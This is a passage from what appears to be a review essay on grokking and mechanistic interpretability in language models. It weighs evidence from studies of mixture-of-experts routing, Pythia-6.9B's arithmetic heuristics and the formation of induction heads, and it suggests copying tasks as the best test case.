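Their most interesting finding is that the paths inputs took through the experts diverged as the model memorized, then became more alike again although the loss was no longer falling. Early in training, most inputs had taken nearly the same path. The small networks likewise become more complex as they memorize and simpler as they generalize. Both their measures of the paths correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, mostly above 0.92 in absolute value. But they left out versions of the model from before accuracy began to rise, so each correlation rests on fewer than ten points, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate. The measures also don't come from a known mechanism, because the choice of experts doesn't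 reveal what the experts compute.

### The nearest candidates

None of these studies explains a mechanism, its formation and its generalization together in a large model. For arithmetic, work on Pythia-6.9B comes closest, because researchers have described how the model adds and its developers published versions from throughout training. Nikankin and colleagues examined versions from step 23,000 to step 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually and already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic performance in the early versions, and the researchers found no earlier mechanism that the heuristics replaced. In the P = 113 network, by contrast, rotations replace stored answers. But the step 23,000 version of Pythia was the first they found to be good at arithmetic, so any earlier phase of memorization would have been over. Determining whether the model ever generalized late would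 require studying the versions before it and finding out which sums occurred in the training text.

The other candidate is induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. If a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later the name Ada again, the head raises the logit of Lovelace. An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which word came before. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite Catherine Olsson and her colleagues, who argued in 2022 that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning.

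Olsson and her colleagues found that induction heads form within a short period early in training, at about the same time as models become much better at using context. These heads can copy any words that repeat, which explains why the ability extends to new text. The researchers tested the connection by removing heads in small models without MLP layers, but for larger models their evidence was mostly that the two changes occurred together.

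This account doesn't include the delay. A stored list is of little use in a model that rarely sees the same text twice, so the heads don't have to replace one. Nanda and colleagues' small transformers grokked the task of continuing a repeated sequence only when examples were limited, which suggests that a delay would appear if a model saw the same text repeatedly. Li, Fan and Zhou also mention a study by Ang Lv and colleagues, who examined grokking on a copying task in a transformer with 162 million weights. That model is hundreds of times larger than the P = 113 network, so copying may be the best task for attempting the full explanation again.
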